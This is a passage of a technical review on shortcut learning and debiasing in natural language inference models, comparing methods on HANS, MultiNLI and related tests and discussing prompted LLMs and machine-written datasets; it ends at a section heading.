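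Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that the more a method debiases a model's predictions, the more its representations encode the shortcut. The comparison with ordinary training supports this for overlap in MultiNLI, but the relation is weak among the eight debiased models. The correlation between compression and the gain on HANS is only 0.36, which could easily be chance with so few models. Confidence regularisation has one of the highest compression values and the smallest gain.

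Other results are more mixed. Among models trained on SNLI, the ordinary one had a compression of 4.6 for overlap. Two debiased models had lower compression (4.1 and 4.2) but did better on HANS. For negation in MultiNLI, compression rose slightly in every debiased model, from 2.4 to between 2.6 and 2.9, but several did no better than the ordinary model on the hard subset. How easily a probe can read a cue can therefore change independently of how much the cue misleads the model.

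The increase in compression after debiasing was largely specific to the cue. When the researchers probed for nine general sentence properties, such as the tense of the main verb, compression for most of them was about the same as after ordinary training.

### Should the cue be gone?

This increase may occur because a model has to represent a cue to discount it. Residual learning rewards a model less for predicting "entailment" when the words match. The model could then ignore overlap, or detect it and lower the probability of entailment. Detecting it would make overlap easier to extract from the model's representations and raise accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS. It would also produce the over-correction that several residual methods showed on the entailed half. Mendelson and Belinkov report only the non-entailed half, so their results cannot distinguish between the two responses.

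A model may also need the cue for the task itself, as it does with negation. Joshi and colleagues argue that it is therefore unsurprising to find such features in a model's representations after debiasing. Mendelson and Belinkov likewise say that it is not necessarily bad if a cue becomes easier to extract. Their probe only detects whether a negation word is present, and the model may be using the same information to work out what the sentence means.

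This is a more serious problem for adversarial training than for residual learning, because it makes complete success undesirable. If a classifier could tell from h that an SNLI hypothesis contains "nobody", it could predict contradiction and almost always be right. To defeat every possible adversary, the encoder would have to make hypotheses with "nobody" indistinguishable from others. The main classifier then couldn't tell "Nobody is playing music" from "Somebody is playing music", whatever the premise. Erasing a cue makes sense when the cue is irrelevant, like the letter c in the toy dataset, but most known hypothesis cues in SNLI are ordinary words with meanings.

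A successful probe shows that information is available, but the model's own classifier may not use it. For example, a new classifier could read the label from the random encoder's vectors, although that encoder had never learned the task. When a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot find. A nonlinear classifier recovered 66% from vectors that had given a linear one 44%. Only tests of the model's answers, such as those with rewritten premises, can show whether the model relies on "nobody".

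## Which methods do best on the same tests, and what do they break?

Most of the papers described so far compared their own method with their own baseline, on test sets they chose. No study appears to run filtering, counterfactual data, residual learning and adversarial training on the same model and the same tests. Recent comparisons mostly cover only one or two of these families. *DBR*, for example, names eight rival methods, all of which change the training rather than the data.

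The broadest comparison is probably *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, by the group behind HypoNLI. They trained BERT-base on MultiNLI with corrections for three shortcuts, first separately and then together. They modeled overlap with Clark and colleagues' bias-only model, hypothesis cues with RoBERTa trained on the hypotheses alone, and sentence length with a classifier trained on the lengths of the two sentences. They applied each correction in two ways, by reweighting and by product of experts.

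In the table, "hypothesis patterns" is a set of about 370 MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a phrase that points to the wrong label. "General" is the average score on four ordinary inference tests: RTE, SICK, SciTail and the NLI Diagnostics. Each figure is the median of three runs.

| Correction to BERT-base | SNLI-hard | Hypothesis patterns | HANS | General | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
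| None | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| Overlap, reweighting | 70.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 56.8 | 84.2 |
| Overlap, product of experts | 71.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis, reweighting | 72.6 | 74.7 | 65.7 | 57.5 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis, product of experts | 71.8 | 73.0 | 63.8 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
| Length, reweighting | 72.6 | 75.2 | 56.9 | 57.9 | 80.3 |
| Length, product of experts | 72.3 | 73.3 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 80.9 |
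| All three, weights multiplied | 71.9 | 71.7 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 84.0 |
| All three, predictions multiplied | 71.3 | 70.4 | 61.5 | 55.9 | 81.2 |
| Ensemble of the three reweighted models | 72.6 | 73.9 | 72.5 | 58.1 | 84.5 |

Using product of experts to counter the word-overlap shortcut raised HANS accuracy by seven points but lowered the score on the hypothesis-pattern test by almost four. Four points on that test is only 14 pairs, so the drop would mean little by itself, but reweighting to counter the same shortcut lowered the score by nearly as much.

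Correcting for overlap clearly helped on the tests for that shortcut. The paper concludes that the other corrections also helped on the tests for their own shortcuts, but its figures don't clearly support this. Reweighting against hypothesis cues gained less than a point on the two matching tests, and product of experts lost a little on both. The length corrections gained half a point on a stress test for length. None of the six single corrections raised the general average.

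Reweighting against length lowered HANS accuracy by seven points and MultiNLI accuracy by three, which is hard to explain. A classifier that sees only sentence lengths is right 41% of the time, so its probabilities are seldom far from one third and the weights it produces should be nearly equal. Training with those weights should therefore resemble ordinary training. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the two halves of HANS, which might have shown what went wrong.

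### Correcting several shortcuts at once

A dataset like MultiNLI has several shortcuts, so the obvious next step is to correct them all. The researchers tried this in three ways. The first multiplies the weights from the three bias-only models. If bⱼ(y) is the probability that model j gives to the correct label y, the weight of a pair is

(1 − b₁(y)) · (1 − b₂(y)) · (1 − b₃(y)).

Using all three corrections together gave 54.6% on HANS, worse than any single correction and nine points worse than no correction. The paper offers no tested explanation, but the formula suggests one. Suppose a contradiction pair has high overlap and a hypothesis containing a word typical of contradictions. The overlap model gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, the hypothesis-only model gives it 0.8 and the length model gives it 0.4. Correcting for overlap alone, this pair has a weight of 0.9, while a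 pair that gets 0.4 from the overlap model has a weight of 0.6. With all three corrections, its weight falls to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.11, while a pair that gets 0.4 from every model has a weight of 0.22. The counterexample to overlap then counts half as much as a pair with no strong cue, because the word in its hypothesis predicts the correct label.

The second way extends the product of experts, so that the main model trains on

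p_a(k) ∝ p_d(k) · b₁(k) · b₂(k) · b₃(k).

This treats the three bias-only models as independent sources of evidence, which they are not. The hypothesis-only model, for instance, can use the length of the hypothesis, so it shares evidence with the length model. Suppose there are two labels, and both models rely on the same cue and correctly give one label a probability of 0.8. Multiplying their predictions gives odds of 16 to 1 for that label, although the true odds are 4 to 1. To fit the data, the main model has to learn odds of 4 to 1 for the other label, and it still favours that label after the bias-only models are removed. Xiong and colleagues showed that an overconfident bias-only model causes the same over-correction. This version scored 61.5% on HANS and had the lowest general average in the table.

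Both combinations also include the length correction, which lowered HANS accuracy on its own, so it may account for some of the loss.

The third way trains the three reweighted models separately and then combines their predictions, so the corrections can't interfere with one another during training. The ensemble scored 72.5% on HANS, more than any of its members, and matched or beat ordinary BERT on every test in the table. But ensembles often beat their members whatever they were trained for, and the researchers did not test an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models. As a partial check, they later combined three RoBERTa-large models trained without debiasing. That ensemble scored 77.5% on HANS, compared with 79.6% for a single model, so combining models does not always help on HANS. Running an ensemble of three also takes three times as much computation as running one model.

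### Augmentation and more varied data

The same study tested three generic ways of adding data, none of which targets a known shortcut. Each doubles the size of MultiNLI.

- Text swap exchanges premise and hypothesis. A contradiction stays a contradiction, but an entailment may not stay an entailment, so an ensemble of RoBERTa-large models relabels the other pairs.
- Word substitution replaces words in the hypothesis, either with synonyms from a dictionary or with words that BERT-large considers likely in that position.
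- Paraphrase translates the hypothesis into German and back.

Three annotators checked 50 new pairs of each kind. The "swap test" below consists of MultiNLI pairs with their sentences exchanged.

| Added data | Labels judged correct | SNLI-hard | Hypothesis patterns | HANS | Swap test | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.2 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Text swap | 84.0% | 71.7 | 72.8 | 63.5 | 86.8 | 57.6 |
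| Synonyms | 82.0% | 69.8 | 72.0 | 62.4 | 82.8 | 57.4 |
| Words chosen by BERT | 88.1% | 71.0 | 72.8 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 57.7 |
| Paraphrase | 92.9% | 72.1 | 74.6 | 66.5 | 83.1 | 57.7 |

Text swap slightly lowered scores on both tests for hypothesis cues, even though it should weaken those cues by moving them into the premise. Its largest gain was on the test made by the same operation. Paraphrasing did best on HANS, though it gained under three points, and produced the most reliable labels. All four versions slightly lowered the general average. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* (2020) similarly found that simple changes to the data reduced word-based shortcuts only slightly.

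Merging datasets that different people had collected in different ways worked better for RoBERTa-base. Trained on MultiNLI alone, it scored 72.0% on HANS. This rose to 73.3% with SNLI added, to 75.1% with DNLI (a set of other language tasks recast as inference) and to 77.0% with Adversarial NLI. The general average hardly changed until Adversarial NLI was added, when it rose from 61.8 to 63.4. SNLI-hard accuracy rose six points when SNLI was added, but only because that test then came from a dataset the model had trained on.

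The merged set has 1.35 million pairs, more than three times as many as MultiNLI, and the study has no control of equal size, so quantity may explain some of the gain. The gain on HANS also does not extend to the larger model, RoBERTa-large, which scored 80.0% with MultiNLI alone and 79.6% with all four datasets. Adding Adversarial NLI in the WANLI experiments did not change RoBERTa-large's HANS score either.

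With ordinary training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large scored 80.0% on HANS, at least seven points above every corrected version of BERT-base. It also raised the general average from 58.0 to 66.1, which no correction did. BERT-large, also with ordinary training, scored 70.4% on HANS, within a point of BERT-base with product of experts.

### Separate encoders and erased directions

In *Generalization in NLI*, Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) compared a different set of approaches, two of which resemble adversarial training. They trained all the models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS.

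A Siamese network encodes the premise and the hypothesis separately and compares the two vectors. This bottleneck was intended to force the model to learn more abstract patterns. With trainable BERT encoders, the network reached 77% to 79% on MultiNLI and 51% to 53% on HANS, which is close to chance. Adversarial training depends on separate vectors of this kind, so it starts with an architecture that doesn't cope with word order and loses several points on MultiNLI before any debiasing.

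The second, called HEX, projects BERT's output away from the output of a naive model that sees only superficial features. It scored 50.6% on HANS but only 56.3% on MultiNLI. With MultiNLI accuracy that low, the HANS score is weak evidence of whether the shortcut is gone. The result comes from a single run.

Adapters, small trainable layers inside a model whose other weights stay fixed, scored 3 to 16 points lower on HANS than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Training on hard examples chosen by dataset cartography worked for RoBERTa-large only with about a quarter of the data, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers added another 13%. Someone without HANS results would not know how much data to use. For BERT-base, the researchers found no amount that worked.

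Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found similar results for erasure in *UNMASK*. They had a language model propose shortcuts, each written as a short program that checks the text for a pattern. They kept ten that predicted a label in MultiNLI, then edited each pattern out of examples to see whether a trained model's answer changed. Nine of the ten affected BERT's answers, and six affected RoBERTa's. They then used the confirmed shortcuts in several debiasing methods.

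Product of experts and a variant with extra weights raised BERT's HANS accuracy from about 52% to 64% and 65%, respectively, while lowering its MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. LEACE, which erases the directions in a model's vectors that a linear classifier could use to detect the shortcut, lowered BERT's MultiNLI accuracy by about 15 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% on HANS and gained only about four points from the best method. The comparison includes neither filtering nor training on counterfactual examples.

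Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the methods on a dataset of toxic comments, and the ranking changed. Retraining only the model's last layer on balanced groups did best, though it had not helped on HANS, and product of experts fell well behind. A ranking based on HANS may therefore be a poor guide to how well the methods handle shortcuts in another task.

### What over-correction looks like

HANS covers only pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. To study pairs with less overlap, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI with standard training and sorted SNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise.

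| Hypothesis words found in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Above 0 to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The overlap shortcut is strong only when the overlap is complete. A single new word in the hypothesis often weakens it, so HANS is a narrower test than its use suggests. Models also take low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. BERT correctly classified barely more than half of the entailed pairs that shared few words.

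Some of this may not be a shortcut, because recognising low-overlap entailments can take more knowledge, as in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues. In one such pair, the premise describes young people playing poker at a table, and the hypothesis is "Youthful Human beings are gathered around a flat surface to play a card game."

Bhargava and colleagues inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in MultiNLI examples that were hard for the model, which reduced the exact word overlap between premise and hypothesis. BERT's accuracy fell by 29 points on contradictions but rose by 18 on entailed pairs, where it should have fallen if low overlap always suggested non-entailment. Misspelled words are unlike the training data, so this is weak evidence about ordinary low-overlap pairs, but the models evidently don't just become steadily more likely to predict entailment as overlap increases.

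Rajaee and colleagues then tested three remedies: training for 20 passes instead of three, further training on forgettable examples, and product of experts with TinyBERT. On pairs with low word overlap, all three behaved much like the ordinary model, so remedies aimed at pairs with matching words had left the reverse cue in place.

Over-correction is a separate problem, and it showed at full overlap.

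| Training on MultiNLI | MultiNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.2% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
| BERT, forgettable examples | 82.7% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT, product of experts | 80.0% | 71.6% | 62.2% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.2% | 98.5% | 48.2% |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 85.6% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 84.6% | 79.3% | 71.4% |

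On HANS, product of experts gave BERT the largest gain on non-entailed pairs but lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs by 27 points, so the average rose by only three points. Forgettable examples did better overall, with nearly the same gain on non-entailed pairs and a far smaller loss on entailed ones. Product of experts did better on WANLI, where it raised BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6%, compared with 59.0% for forgettable examples.

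The damage also varies across the three heuristics in HANS, which *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) scores separately. Under product of experts, accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 99.5% to 90.2% for lexical overlap but by only two or three points for the subsequence and constituent pairs. Average accuracy on the entailed half was 94.5%, well above the 71.6% that Rajaee and colleagues measured for a method of the same name. The higher figure matches that of the milder version in *Learning from others' mistakes*, which adds the ordinary loss. Results labelled "product of experts" in different papers may therefore come from models that behave quite differently.

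Rajaee and colleagues also tested whether forgettable examples help because they include non-entailed pairs with high overlap. They removed the 6,350 such pairs with at least 80% overlap and repeated the second stage of training. Accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS was 56% for BERT and 70% for RoBERTa with the pairs, and 51% and 61% without them. The researchers describe this as no notable effect, which is fair for overall HANS accuracy but not for RoBERTa's accuracy on the non-entailed half. Most of the gain remained, but both models had already seen the removed pairs in the first stage, so the experiment does not show that a model could reach these scores without ever training on them.

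### How much of a gain is luck?

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On non-entailed HANS pairs that target lexical overlap, it ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. On pairs that only swap subject and object, it ranged from 0% to 66%.

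With a standard deviation of 12 points, even averages of five runs are rough. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 12 × √(2/5), or about 7.6 points. If a method's runs vary as much as ordinary ones, it would have to gain some 15 points on this category before chance became an unlikely explanation. With three runs, which is common, it would have to gain about 20. Scores for the whole of HANS are steadier, because this category is by far the most variable and makes up only a sixth of the test.

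Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured those overall scores with ten runs per model. The best and worst runs differed by about four points on HANS, which is as large as some published gains, and by about ten on the stress test for numerical reasoning. But SNLI-hard was about as stable as an ordinary test set.

They traced the instability to the way these tests are made. Let cᵢ be 1 if a model answers example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on n examples is

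(1/n²) · [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)], with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

If the answers to HANS's 30,000 examples varied independently, their covariances would be zero and accuracy would have a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points. But each template generates a thousand pairs, so a small change in the model flips many answers together. In measurements on real models, the covariances between answers contributed more to the variance in accuracy than the variances of individual answers did. A test like HANS therefore provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests, and generating more pairs from the same templates would not help.

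The training code can matter more than the seed. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI with a standard library script and with one of their own. MultiNLI accuracy was about 84% with both, but HANS accuracy averaged 54% over 3 runs with the library script and 69% over 16 runs with their own. They also found that longer fine-tuning generally helped. In the papers they surveyed, ordinary BERT-base scored between 50.0% and 62.5% on HANS.

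A gain over a weak baseline can thus be smaller than the difference between two ordinary training setups. *CausalAPM* (2023), for example, reports a HANS score of 71.1%, the best among the debiasing methods it compares, but only two points above the score Bhargava and colleagues got from BERT-base without debiasing. Rerunning the rival methods, as *Guide the Learner* (2023) does, avoids comparing results from different groups' code, but the comparison is fair only if each method gets suitable settings.

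### Settings chosen on the challenge set

Those settings are the other reason published gains are hard to compare. Researchers normally pick the version of a model that does best on ordinary development data. Zhou and colleagues tracked accuracy throughout training and found that scores on MultiNLI and SNLI rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.95, but correlated only weakly with scores on many challenge sets. Ordinary development data is therefore a poor guide to which version will do well on those challenge sets.

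Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues each chose one of their settings by looking at the challenge set. Wu and colleagues used the development half of MultiNLI's hard subsets while designing their method, so they learned which kind of shift to prepare for, though they did not see the test examples. *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (2023) drops early stopping when HANS is the target, because accuracy on MultiNLI's validation sets is likely to fall as HANS accuracy improves. This is sensible, but it depends on knowing the test in advance. Not all papers say how they chose their settings, so it is unclear how many others do something similar.

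*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* trained ordinary BERT-base on MultiNLI, without any debiasing, and selected the model either on MultiNLI's own development data or on development data from each target test. Selecting on the target test's data added 1.0 point on SICK, 1.2 on SciTail and 2.5 on DNLI, and at most 0.3 on RTE, Adversarial NLI and SNLI. Selection alone could therefore account for gains like the 0.7 to 1.7 points that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues got from the focal loss on ten other datasets, since they tuned its strength on each one.

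## Do larger language models still need these remedies?

RoBERTa-large with ordinary training does better on HANS than most debiased versions of BERT-base. Whether larger models still need debiasing depends on why they do better. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretraining helps a model learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. They fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI, five times each.

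| Model | Pretraining text | MultiNLI matched | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random starting weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

MultiNLI has 727 training pairs like those in the non-entailed half of HANS, where every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a stricter rule.) To test whether the models had learned from such pairs, Tu and colleagues deleted increasing numbers of MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the highest word overlap. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random examples.

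Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered HANS accuracy for every model, while the random deletions did not affect it. Once 6.4% of the training data (about 25,000 pairs) was gone, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Only 727 pairs have complete overlap, so pairs with partial overlap probably help too. Reif and Schwartz later saw a similar drop in RoBERTa-large when they trained it only on the part of MultiNLI that follows the majority pattern.

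Pretraining therefore seems to reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs, but not to zero, and some patterns need more than others. Quora Question Pairs has 247 counterexamples of the kind that PAWS tests, where two questions contain the same words but differ in meaning. After training on Quora, RoBERTa-large still scored 39.5% on PAWS, hardly better than BERT-base at 36.1%. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%, but about 12,000 PAWS examples were barely enough to reach 90%. PAWS sentences are more than twice as long as those in HANS and have more complex grammar.

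Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT-base's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. Most of this gain depended on 228 of the counterexamples in the Quora data. Removing them lowered accuracy to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples lowered it only to 44.3%. On HANS, the same kind of training helped BERT-base but not RoBERTa.

### Prompted models on the old tests

A prompted model receives the task as text, sometimes with a few solved examples, and its weights stay the same. Since nobody has fine-tuned it on MultiNLI for the test, it may not have learned that dataset's shortcuts. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a collection called Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, altered versions of those pairs, and 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic. One alteration adds a clause with a negation, such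 as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another repeats a harmless clause five times, and a third rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

The researchers prompted the models in four ways: asking for the label directly, giving three solved MultiNLI examples, telling the model to reason step by step, and combining solved examples with reasoning. In the table, each of the three HANS columns gives accuracy on entailed pairs, then on non-entailed pairs.

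| Model and prompt | MultiNLI | Added negation | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 85.6% | 54.3% | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9% | 49.7% | 96.7 / 99.3 | 91.3 / 71.3 | 94.0 / 92.0 |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 81.3% | 58.3% | 94.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 61.3 | 96.0 / 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 56.7% | 39.8% | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
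| GPT-3.5, three examples | 61.7% | 50.0% | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning | 64.7% | 51.5% | 75.3 / 77.3 | 65.3 / 59.3 | 78.7 / 35.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, direct | 57.7% | 52.4% | 66.9 / 40.7 | 61.6 / 53.8 | 77.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 57.8% | 45.2% | 100.0 / 3.6 | 99.8 / 3.1 | 99.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, reasoning | 60.3% | 56.6% | 74.4 / 69.7 | 69.6 / 44.7 | 72.0 / 25.3 |

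GPT-4 averaged about 90% accuracy on the HANS pairs when asked directly, well above fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Lexical overlap alone no longer misled it, but it still accepted as entailed about a quarter of the hypotheses that copied an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it.

Adding three solved examples from MultiNLI to the prompt made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B much more likely to answer "entailment" on HANS. On lexical overlap, GPT-3.5 gained 24 points on entailed pairs and lost 45 on non-entailed ones. When Yuan and colleagues took its examples from the shortcut tests instead, it scored 86.3% on entailed pairs and 90.3% on non-entailed ones. They describe the results with these examples as still worse than with no examples, but in their figures the average of the two scores is higher for all three heuristics. The choice of examples in a prompt can therefore strengthen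 or weaken a shortcut, much as the choice of training data does in fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but the evidence is mixed. Reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs by 14 points and lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs by 12. They also cite a gain of 41 points for Llama 2 13B on non-entailed constituent pairs, but the same model lost 42 points on the entailed ones, so its average stayed at 48%. Without reasoning, it nearly always answered "entailment"; with reasoning, it did something like guessing. Written reasoning can also repeat the shortcut. In one published example, the model read "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor" and wrongly inferred that the judge knew the lawyer.

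The claim that larger models rely more on shortcuts holds only for some models and prompts. When prompts included solved examples, accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 75.3% for Llama 2 7B to 48.5% for 13B and 3.6% for 70B. Without examples, all three scored between 40% and 43%. GPT-4 did best overall.

The added negation lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points and made it answer "contradiction" more often. Repeating a harmless clause lowered the score by 18 points, so part of the loss is probably because the sentences are odd, as it was for the models Naik and colleagues tested. Some labels are also debatable. One of the six added clauses, "and history never change", is not a truism and does not follow from an ordinary premise.

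All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, before companies released models trained to reason at length before answering. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to the models of 2026.

### Hypotheses that a model remembers as true

A hypothesis-only classifier learns which words go with which label, but a large language model can ignore the premise because it has memorized the hypothesis as a fact. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B.

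1. They took pairs from Levy/Holt, a dataset of short statements that each relate two things, many of them named. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".
2. They asked the model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. If it answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as remembered.
3. They replaced the verb phrase of the premise with a random one that suited the same kinds of things, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis no longer followed.
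4. They gave the model the new pair, with four solved examples of the task, and recorded whether it still answered "entailment".

GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41% of the remembered hypotheses and 19% of the others, making the error 2.2 times as likely for remembered hypotheses. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. The researchers found that 9.6% of the new pairs were true entailments, but these would have to be very unevenly distributed to explain such a gap. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true only lowered the two rates to 39% and 18%.

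In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed the names but kept the relation the same. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. LLaMA and PaLM also did worst with common names. The researchers conclude that the models use names to retrieve memorised information, and that new inferences about a name are harder for them when it appears often in the training data.

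To measure the effect on performance, they separated the original pairs in which relying on memory would give the right answer from those in which it would give the wrong one. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, LLaMA 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM 79.1 and 31.5. Memory is probably not the only cause, because GPT-3.5 still had a 48-point gap when the names were replaced by placeholders such as "location X", which should make remembered facts useless. On RTE, PaLM's gap was under four points even with the original names.

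Word frequency is a second cue from pretraining. Specific words are rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". In tests with random premises and placeholders for names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. The general words in SNLI's entailed hypotheses are a related cue.

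Editing an inference dataset cannot remove what a model memorised in pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) compares the effect of this memory to that of a hypothesis-only model, but traces it to pretraining rather than to artifacts in a labelled dataset. The paper also notes that researchers have reduced the influence of memory in other tasks by using counterfactual examples or replacing names with their types. Counterfactual examples might train a model to rely less on what it memorised. Replacing names has a drawback, since GPT-3.5 identified only 75.7% of the entailments in Levy/Holt when given placeholders.

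### What the benchmarks still measure

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) asked whether inference datasets are still useful for comparing large models. They tested three Llama 3.1 models (8B, 70B and 405B) and three Mistral models, all base versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. Without solved examples in the prompt, all six models did poorly on every dataset except αNLI, where the task is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. Adding one example improved accuracy a great deal, and the improvement stopped at around ten examples.

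The larger models beat the smaller ones on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and Adversarial NLI. The best scores on some benchmarks were between 80% and 90%, but no model exceeded 70% on the third round of Adversarial NLI. The researchers also trained two models from scratch so they could search the training text for test examples. Having seen parts of the test examples during training did not noticeably raise these two models' scores.

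Many of the remaining errors on MultiNLI may be reasonable answers to ambiguous examples. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found that all of them were open to interpretation to some degree. In one, the premise is "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The dataset label is contradiction, but the model classified the example as neutral, as did 31 of 100 people.

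Those 100 judgements come from ChaosNLI, which contains about 1,500 examples from each of MultiNLI, SNLI and αNLI, with every example relabelled by 100 people. The new majority label differed from the original for 32% of the MultiNLI examples and 25% of the SNLI ones. On the MultiNLI part, Llama 3.1 405B scored 64.0% with the original labels and 69.7% with the new ones. These examples are much harder than average, so they don't show how common wrong labels are in the full datasets.

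Hard subsets and filtered test sets tend to collect examples with disputed labels. As models approach the limit set by human agreement, a low score on such a set becomes weaker evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. HANS is less affected because its templates determine its labels, but it covers only a few constructions.

### Datasets written by language models

Language models now also write training data and can introduce their own hypothesis cues. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions as SNLI's crowd workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs. The researchers checked 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% of SNLI's.

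BERT classifiers given only the hypothesis scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The machine-written datasets also had simpler cues. A naive Bayes classifier with just ten words as features scored over 60% on each of them but hardly beat the baseline on SNLI.

The table shows the most frequent give-away word for each label, meaning a word that appears with that label in at least 80% of its occurrences. The numbers are how often each word occurs in the training hypotheses. The SNLI sample is the same size as the other datasets.

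| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | Humans (128) | tall (418) | sleeping (1,747) |
| Llama 2 70B | person (22,264) | Someone (4,092) | celebrity (2,359) |
| Mistral 7B | There (16,707) | be (5,154) | The (38,491) |
| GPT-4 | person (11,764) | to (7,087) | swimming (16,281) |

The cues are of familiar kinds, with general words in entailed hypotheses, purposes and feelings in neutral ones, and incompatible activities in contradictions. But the models reused the same wording far more than people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" over 10,000 times, and about a third of its contradictions contain "swimming". Some cue words, including "There" for entailment and Llama's "Someone" for neutral, probably come from the examples in the instructions.

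The cues also carry over from crowd workers to language models. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's dataset, higher than on SNLI itself, so replacing crowd workers with a language model made the old shortcut stronger. The study used the models' unfiltered output, whereas WANLI, which combined machine writing with filtering and human judgement, had weaker hypothesis cues than MultiNLI.

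### Remedies for larger models

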